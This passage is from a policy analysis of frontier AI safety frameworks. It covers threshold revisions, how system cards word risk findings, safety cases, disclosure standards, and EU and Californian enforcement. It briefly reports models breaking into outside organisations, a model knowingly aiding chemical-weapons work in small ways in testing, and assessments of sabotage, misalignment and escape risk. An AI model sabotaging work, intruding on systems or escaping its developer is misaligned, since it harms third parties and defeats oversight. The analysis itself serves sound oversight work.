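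A company can also change a threshold or the safeguards that the threshold requires. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get that access through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few capable employees. The argument is plausible, but the standard Anthropic met at release was easier than the one it had published two months earlier.

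Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, again shortly before a release, and said the new version followed the threat more closely. In June, it judged that its new model Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These judgments are compatible because the revised threshold requires a model to replace a scarce specialist, not merely to help a great deal. Mythos 5 would presumably have crossed a threshold set at significant help for such groups, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the wording to get the result it wanted.

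The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of the policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now commits to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

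In April 2025, OpenAI made a smaller allowance for competition, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI itself would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

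Defenders of Anthropic's change reply that the old promises were weaker than they looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay that Anthropic did not endorse, notes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. GovAI's analysts concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. This seems right, but a promise that is damaging to break can put more pressure on a company than a plan it can revise, even if the promise isn't binding.

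Some revisions have made the rules stricter. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and it must disclose when it has removed material from the public version. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review. OpenAI tightened its controls on internal training and testing in August 2026 and promised to revise its framework to cover them. Google DeepMind added a set of "tracked" capability levels in some domains and raised one of its security standards. The outside review that called its governance section thin described the update as an improvement overall.

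Another reply to the self-grading objection is to let outsiders check the work. Anthropic (2025) commissioned METR to review its pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users' work, and published the review. Under the current policy, though, unless the trust requests a review, one is required only when a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic has rewritten that threshold twice in 2026. In July it specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools are dramatically speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. The revised wording therefore also affects when an outside review is required.

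*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have reached only 52%. These scores predate the 2026 revisions, and they measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The criteria are also demanding for a young field. Low scores still matter when the written framework is the only standard outsiders can use to judge a release.

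Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for standards they would not set alone. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

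## How is uncertainty reported to the people who decide?

The executives who approve a release can ask their own testers what a score means, but regulators, customers and journalists usually have only what the company wrote about it. That account gets shorter at every stage. A test log records each command and answer, including refusals and broken tools. The system card reduces the log to a score and some commentary, its opening summary reduces the commentary to a sentence or two, and a headline may include only part of that. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, warns that readers of a system card may see the outcome without all the steps that connect it to the evidence.

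Details lost at the first stage can matter a great deal. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, Rodriguez and colleagues did not discover that bad advice from the models was a cause of failure until they went back to the notebooks and conversations.

### One finding in three wordings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It states its finding on whether the model had crossed CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, more firmly towards the front of the document than in later sections.

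The automated tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' screening, and it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubted that this test showed whether the designs would work biologically. In the results section, Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

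In the section on overall findings, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as having the capability. It summarized this in the executive summary as "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", and mentioned "some uncertainty" in the next sentence without saying how much.

The threshold also changed between the full definition and the summary. Under the full definition, a model must "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential, whereas in the summary it need only "meaningfully help" someone synthesise a known weapon. Making a weapon is easier than making and deploying one, so someone who read only the summary would think the threshold was lower than it is.

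Anthropic would have applied the same safeguards under any of the three wordings. But the wording matters to anyone trying to establish when models became able to help novices make weapons, because what one part of the document presents as a precaution reads like a measurement in another. The summary also omits that the human testers disagreed. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

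### What the phrases commit a developer to

The table lists phrases from the same system card.

| Phrase | Subject | What it commits Anthropic to |
|---|---|---|
| "may cross" | Help with known weapons | Crossing is possible, at any probability above zero. |
| "conservatively treated as having" | The same threshold, for earlier models | Anthropic will apply the safeguards. It makes no claim that the models have the capability. |
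| "we judge that the model has" | The same threshold, in the summary | Anthropic believes that the model has crossed. |
| "does not cross" | Help with novel weapons | The model lacks the capability, a claim that later evidence could prove wrong. |
| "inconclusive" | Running influence campaigns | Nothing in either direction, although the score fell in the range linked to a threshold. |
| "have not found evidence of" | A critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1 | A search found nothing. How much this is worth depends on how hard people searched. |

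The precautionary decisions on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra were based on "cannot rule out", which means much the same as "may cross". Both phrases are true whether the probability of a crossing is 2% or 60%. In the previous section's invented examples, safeguards were justified above a probability of 2.5% for the biological model and 28% for the cyber model. An executive who hears only that testers "cannot rule out" a crossing doesn't know whether the probability is above either figure.

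A single word can change the meaning of an overall risk rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally rated the risk from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. In the September card for the 5.1 models, it changed the rating to "low rather than very low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Someone who had read only the uncorrected June summary would have seen "low" both times and missed the change.

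A company can also weaken a claim without changing the rating. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In a copy of the report dated 7 April, it said it needed to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and believed it had an achievable path to doing so. In a copy dated 11 April, it claimed only an achievable path to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of failure it had already identified. The later claim is much weaker, but a reader who checked only the rating would miss the change.

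### What reaches the headline

In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also reported that in testing the model had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". SOFX, a defence news site, covered the report in *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). The article's opening sentence omitted "in small ways", which made the finding more alarming, and "not negligible", which made the overall rating more reassuring.

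Journalists also choose which finding to report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led with the new misalignment rating and missed a more serious gap in the biological safeguards. Contractors had been using models without the usual filters, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

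To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web reports Anthropic's conclusion that the gap was "very unlikely" to have raised real-world risk. That seems reasonable for the conversations staff read. Whether it holds for the millions they didn't read depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous conversation, which a regulator would want to know.

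### Do numbers help?

"Very unlikely" means different things to different people. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested this in a 2019 online experiment, *Verbal Probabilities*, with 924 people. They used the US intelligence agencies' official scale, on which "very unlikely" means a probability of 5% to 20% and "likely" means 55% to 80%. When participants saw only the words, their interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time on average. Adding the range in brackets after the word raised this to 66%. Putting the ranges in a table that readers could click to open, or in a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, did not substantially improve the match.

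Numeric ranges helped a lot when readers could not avoid seeing them, but even then a third of interpretations were wrong. A regulator who reads risk reports for a living might do better than the participants in an experiment. But a regulator who knows the intelligence scale could do worse with a company's report if the company means something else by the same words. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe misalignment that was both widespread and undetected. On the intelligence scale, that would be a chance of at least one in twenty, and Anthropic presumably meant something much lower.

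Numbers can also mislead if they give only part of the uncertainty. Error bars usually show how much a score might vary if testers repeated the same test, but not how much it might vary if they changed the test. Between releases, Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions with images. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 under the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower under the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is probably right, but a reader comparing two system cards could easily have mistaken a difference for progress. OpenAI warns that scores from its older cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones.

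A test of statistical significance checks only whether chance alone could explain a difference. In its results for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI put an asterisk beside significant changes in how well the model avoided producing prohibited content, but a missing asterisk does not show that the model stayed the same. The score for sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806 and got an asterisk, while the score for hateful content fell further, from 0.904 to 0.827, and did not. The test counts only the prompts on which one of the two models compared passes and the other fails, so a larger fall can be less certain if it comes from fewer prompts.

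Upper bounds are better suited to safety decisions because they show how high the model's success rate could be, given the test results. "The model failed all 50 attempts, so its success rate could still be as high as 5.8%" is much more useful to an executive than "cannot rule out" or a score of zero. The bound covers only the test, so someone still has to argue what it implies about the model's behavior in the real world.

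### Safety cases and their weak links

A safety case sets out the full argument for a main claim, such as that the risk from a model is low. It breaks that claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence, so a reader who disagrees can say exactly which part they dispute.

Anthropic's August report makes eight numbered claims about misalignment. It supports the claim that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" with four others. Two of these, based on experience with earlier models and on tests of the current ones, support rating such misalignment "unlikely". The other two, both about training, support rating it "somewhat unlikely".

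Whether four weaker claims add up to a stronger one depends on how much they overlap. Suppose that, starting from even odds, each "unlikely" claim on its own would reduce the probability to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" claim to 35%. These correspond to odds of 0.25 and about 0.54. If the four lines of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

This gives a probability of about 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if the four claims all rest on the same evidence, the combined probability is no lower than the 20% from the strongest claim. Some overlap is quite plausible, because a model that can hide its goals from one kind of test might hide them from several. Readers can't tell from the words alone how much overlap the company assumed.

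An outside review of an earlier Anthropic report shows how a safety case can fail because one step lacks enough evidence. In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development, because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, about 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, by the same calculation that gave 5.8% for 50 failures. Colleagues may also share the same blind spots. METR (2026), which had access to some non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but a decision-maker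 should rely on it less.

A statement of confidence can show how much an estimate is likely to change. Two forecasters might both put a risk at 5%, one after studying a thousand similar cases and the other after talking to 16 people, and only the second should expect to change the estimate much next month. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low but said it was less confident in that rating than before, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it was seeing early signs that AI might be speeding up its research. Including these reasons is more useful than giving the rating alone, because readers then know what to watch.

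### What system cards leave out

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. They drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover the threat that a test concerns, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and people scored, and how the developer interpreted the result. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting it partly.

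STREAM's criteria on interpretation bear most directly on decisions. A developer should state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether it chose them before running the test. In one model answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a hypothetical developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence for that skill and would lead to more tests. Developers should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

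The September card for Mythos 5.1 includes some of this detail. Anthropic gives a numerical mark for each automated biology test and, for one of them, the results of 57 human participants. But it calls a score above 0.80 "notable" without explaining what such a score would prove. The model scored above 0.80 on both virology tasks, and those results did not settle whether it had crossed the threshold.

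Three of STREAM's designers, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, then applied the checklist to model reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), covers the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. On each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Seven criteria were not even partly met by any of the three. No company gave an example question, fully described its elicitation or specified what result would have disproved its conclusion.

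Some of the omissions changed what the scores seemed to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which looks like no progress. When the test's designers required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the others, although on one of the six the experts had taken a harder version.

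McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to judge only a company's reporting, so a clear description of a bad test could earn full marks, and a high score would not mean that a model is safe. The standard also leaves out uplift trials and expert red teaming, on which Anthropic now relies heavily. Broader reviews provide some of the missing information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its wider range of tests and its engagement with outside testers, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety overall.

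### How much do outsiders need to see?

Anthropic says it removes text from its public risk reports because the text might help people misuse a model or might reveal commercially sensitive information. The risk of misuse is a good reason to remove some details. A full test question about weapons can be close to a set of instructions, and an attacker could learn where to look for human help from a list of the steps where a model's advice fails.

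Most of what Reed and colleagues found missing would give an attacker almost no help, such as how many times a company ran a test, how well biologists did on it, or what score would have changed the company's mind. Elicitation methods are riskier to publish, because a method that brings out a model's full ability in a test might do the same for a criminal. McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing example questions with the sensitive parts blacked out. If details are too dangerous to publish, a company can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM gives the same credit for this as for publishing the details.

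For its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The public still could not check the reasoning, but it did not have to rely only on Anthropic's account of what was missing, because METR had also seen the redacted text.

Without such a reviewer, some disputes can't be settled. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, partly because internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The public version of its risk report omits many of those measures. When the next model came out in November, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly disputed the company's position on the same threat in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but a critic without the measures can only argue about whether the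 conclusion is plausible.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone isn't enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors examine the non-public evidence and publish a summary, while boards and sometimes regulators receive the full report. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels to show readers how much the auditors relied on what the company told them. The lowest level matches the best current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

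Private review seems the best available compromise for the most sensitive evidence, but it's a poor reason to withhold the rest. Governments also have to decide what to keep confidential. The EU's regulator receives a Model Report with more detail than the public sees, and the planned US cyber benchmark is classified. Private review also depends on terms that outsiders rarely see. METR was able to publish its unfavourable finding on the February report, but Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of reviews that use confidential information. A model may therefore have no critical review because its developer never agreed to one.

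## What can the European Union do with a model's results?

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand unpublished evidence about a model, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses to supply it. The Commission uses these powers mostly through a department called the AI Office. The Act identifies the models that need the closest scrutiny, requires their providers (the companies that put them on the EU market) to assess the risks, and lets the Commission challenge the assessment. It does not set a test score above which a company must hold a model back.

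### Which models face the extra duties

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, part of its online edition of the Act, puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure directly, the law also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days.

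A provider has to book that much computing in advance, so it usually knows before training starts whether its model will cross the threshold. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and test results can help. For example, a company that spent 2 × 10^25 operations on a mediocre model could submit its low scores as evidence that it is well behind the most capable models. The company has to prove its case, and the duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument.

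A provider generally cannot base a rebuttal on good safeguards. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission explains that a well-protected model still presents systemic risk, even if the safeguards make that risk acceptable.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission says the criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. A small model with an alarming test score could therefore come under the rules, which partly makes up for compute being a weak proxy for danger. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

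For legal purposes, the Commission treats every version that a provider builds from the same large pre-training run as one model. A release with a new name and much better scores may therefore not count as a new model. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a new release built on an old training run may still get the extra time. Outsiders often can't tell whether a release counts as new, because that may depend on unpublished details of the training.

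### From a general duty to a written test

*Article 55*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the main duties. A provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not specify how good an evaluation must be or how much risk is acceptable.

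The voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) supplies much of the detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission, including Samwald, Bengio and Schaake, led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. Following the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive proof. A provider that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

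Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider defines "systemic risk tiers", which work much like the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so a provider whose model reaches the highest tier has to add another. The provider must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when a model will reach the next one.

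Since the companies' biological thresholds contain no numbers, it is debatable whether they are "measurable", a word that the Code's glossary does not define.

The Code sets stricter requirements for the tests themselves. Evaluators must try at least as hard to elicit the model's capabilities as the criminals in the relevant scenario could, and they need access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, while developers sometimes allow only a few days. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one or the provider searches early and cannot find qualified evaluators.

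To use the second exemption, a provider must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. A far more capable model could seem to satisfy this condition on a saturated test. However, the Code asks for state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin, and the provider loses the exemption if it has other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

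### Who decides that the risk is acceptable?

The provider itself compares its estimate of each risk, and of the overall risk, with its own risk tiers or other criteria, and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, improvements in the model after testing, and safeguards that attackers might get around. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size. The risk estimate can be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate".

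If the provider judges the risk acceptable, it can go ahead. If it judges the risk unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, it must keep the model off the market, restrict or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. This is stricter than a rule that applies only at release, because the provider also commits not to continue developing or using a model whose risk it finds unacceptable.

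The provider explains its decision in a Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, an account of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Reed and colleagues found that some of these details, such as elicitation methods and example questions, were missing from public model reports.

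The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. If the Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report at release and the full one up to 15 working days later. The Office may therefore first read the evidence when the model already has millions of users. The Code does not require a provider to wait for the Office's approval before release.

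Providers must update the report if something seriously undermines the justification, such as a major incident or a better test. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

### The powers in force since August 2026

The Commission's main powers are in Article 91, Article 92, Article 93 and Article 101 of the Act.

| Article | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
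|---|---|---|
| 91 | It needs information to assess whether a provider complies. | Demand documents and further information by a deadline. |
| 92 | The information is insufficient, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board. | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can include source code. |
| 93 | Action is "necessary and appropriate". | Request safeguards, or request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. |
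| 101 | A provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses its requests. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

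Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover duties such as documentation, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To request safeguards against such a risk, the Commission must first have carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such condition for a request to restrict or recall the model, though that is a much stronger measure. In practice, the Commission would probably want an evaluation before a recall too, since it has to show that the recall is necessary. It can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without using Article 93.

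### A borderline biological result

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission and does not contest the classification. Under the developer's framework, a model reaches the second biological tier if the share of novices who can complete a set of laboratory tasks is at least twice as high with the model as with only the internet. At that tier, the developer must use strong filters and check the identity of anyone who wants biological help.

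The developer runs a trial and finds that the model raised the success rate by a factor of 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 2.6. The best estimate is below the tier, but the interval extends well above it.

The decision depends on the safety margin. A developer that uses a margin of 10% treats the tier as reached at 1.8 and can sell the model without the extra safeguards. A developer that uses the upper end of the interval gets 2.6, which is above 2, so it has to switch on the safeguards and repeat the assessment before release. Both could say they had applied a margin, but the first would have more trouble justifying its choice, because 10% does not even cover the chance variation in its own trial, let alone weak elicitation.

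Suppose the developer chooses 10% anyway and releases the model. The AI Office reads the Model Report and sees how wide the interval is. It uses Article 91 to ask for the trial records, which show that the model refused about a fifth of the participants' questions. The developer had tested a version with some safeguards on, so 1.6 may understate how much the model could help someone with a jailbreak.

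The Office could then consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, and appoint independent biologists under Article 92. The biologists would be unlikely to repeat the 153-novice trial, because it took eight weeks in the laboratory and cost $1.9 million. They might instead test the least restricted version of the model on the problems that most participants had failed to solve. If it solved nearly all of them, the Office would have good reason to worry but would still have no figure to compare with the tier. Someone at the Commission would have to judge whether the concern was "serious and substantiated".

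The Office could then open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the developer offered to turn on the filters and limit unfiltered access to approved laboratories, the Commission could make that commitment binding and close the case. If the developer refused, the Commission could ask it to adopt the safeguards or restrict the model, and fine it if it did not comply. The developer could argue that its margin was appropriate, that the biologists' test was a poor substitute for a trial, or that a rival's model already offered the same help. Neither the Act nor the Code settles these arguments in advance.

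### What the AI Office has done so far

In the first year after the duties took effect, the Commission relied on cooperation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office discusses with providers how they assess and reduce systemic risk. It reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. The Office still prefers these dialogues but says it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

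On 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect, the AI Office used one of them to send providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who advises companies on compliance, reports this in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says the requests, titled "Simple request for information", were not easy to answer.

In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests concerned incidents in which the companies' models had broken into outside organisations, including the attack on Hugging Face described in the first section. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, adds that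 the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

These requests followed real break-ins, not a score that crossed a tier. Incidents are easier for a regulator to act on than scores because they show what a model did outside the test environment, so nobody has to estimate whether it could. The Code also requires a signatory to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

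Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Article 55 requires providers to address risks that come from developing a model, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or prototyping before release. The Act could therefore arguably cover or exclude a model that escapes during an internal test. The Commission considers that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, for example if that use is essential to a service the company sells in the EU.

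The requests may lead to more formal action. On 4 December, the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations over the summer's incidents. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet fined a provider or ordered a model off the market under these powers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

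Staffing may limit what the Office can do. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for the whole team implementing the Act to reach 200. They thought the existing staff were excellent but so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission was recruiting more people as enforcement began.

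### Should the regulator write the definitions?

Critics argue that more staff and better access would not fix the underlying problem. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office enforces definitions it has little power over. Providers still largely decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. They may also present these decisions as technical details, so that nobody thinks to challenge them.

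One of her examples is how OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra's refusals in a capability test. OpenAI counted them as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. Suppose a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and about 57% if testers leave them out. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it, but the choice depends on a judgment about which mistake would be worse. Another company could make the opposite judgment and report a much lower score for an equally capable model.

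Martino Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where such choices arise. Providers would record what they decided at each point and the principles behind it. The Office would not tell them what to choose, but it could see which companies were consistent outliers and ask them why. She suggests adding this to the next revision of the Code and thinks a first version could draw on existing public documents.

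The case for leaving the definitions to providers is that a regulator's definitions would quickly go out of date. If a law had set a pass mark on a question set that is now saturated, that mark would be useless or misleading. The compute threshold shows how a fixed number can become outdated. The experts who wrote the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it has to notice the problem and act. Providers also know their models best, and the Code lets them use new methods if these work at least as well. Martino Lena accepts part of this argument, since she thinks it is overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards.

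Her taxonomy would make the borderline biological case easier to examine, because the Office could see that one developer used a 10% margin while others used the upper end of a confidence interval. The Office would still have to decide whether 10% was enough, and the taxonomy would not help with that.

The Commission can settle such questions without fixing a pass mark by issuing guidance on how the Act applies, and signatories have agreed to read the Safety and Security chapter in line with guidance from the AI Office. The guidance could, for example, state that a safety margin must at least cover the statistical uncertainty in the provider's own tests. Companies would keep their own tiers and tests, and the rule would not go out of date when a benchmark saturates. Such a rule would have required the hypothetical developer to switch on its safeguards before release. The Commission has also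 said it will consider formal updates to the Code at least every two years, which is slow for a field where tests can saturate within months.

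## How do California, New York and Illinois use companies' own thresholds?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets the state penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework, but the company decides what to promise in it. The legislature defined the disasters it wanted to prevent, but did not specify how capable a model must be before a company adds safeguards, or which safeguards would be enough. New York and Illinois have adopted most of this design.

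Suppose two developers' models each complete 26 of the forty hacking exercises from the first section, and both are released without live monitoring. Developer A had promised live monitoring of any model that completes more than half, so it has broken its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. Developer B had promised only "appropriate safeguards", so it probably hasn't broken its framework, even though its model is as capable and as poorly guarded as A's.

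### What California fixed and what it left open

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024 because he considered it too burdensome. Every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has some duties under SB 53, but the heaviest apply only to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

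Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, set out the definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
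- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

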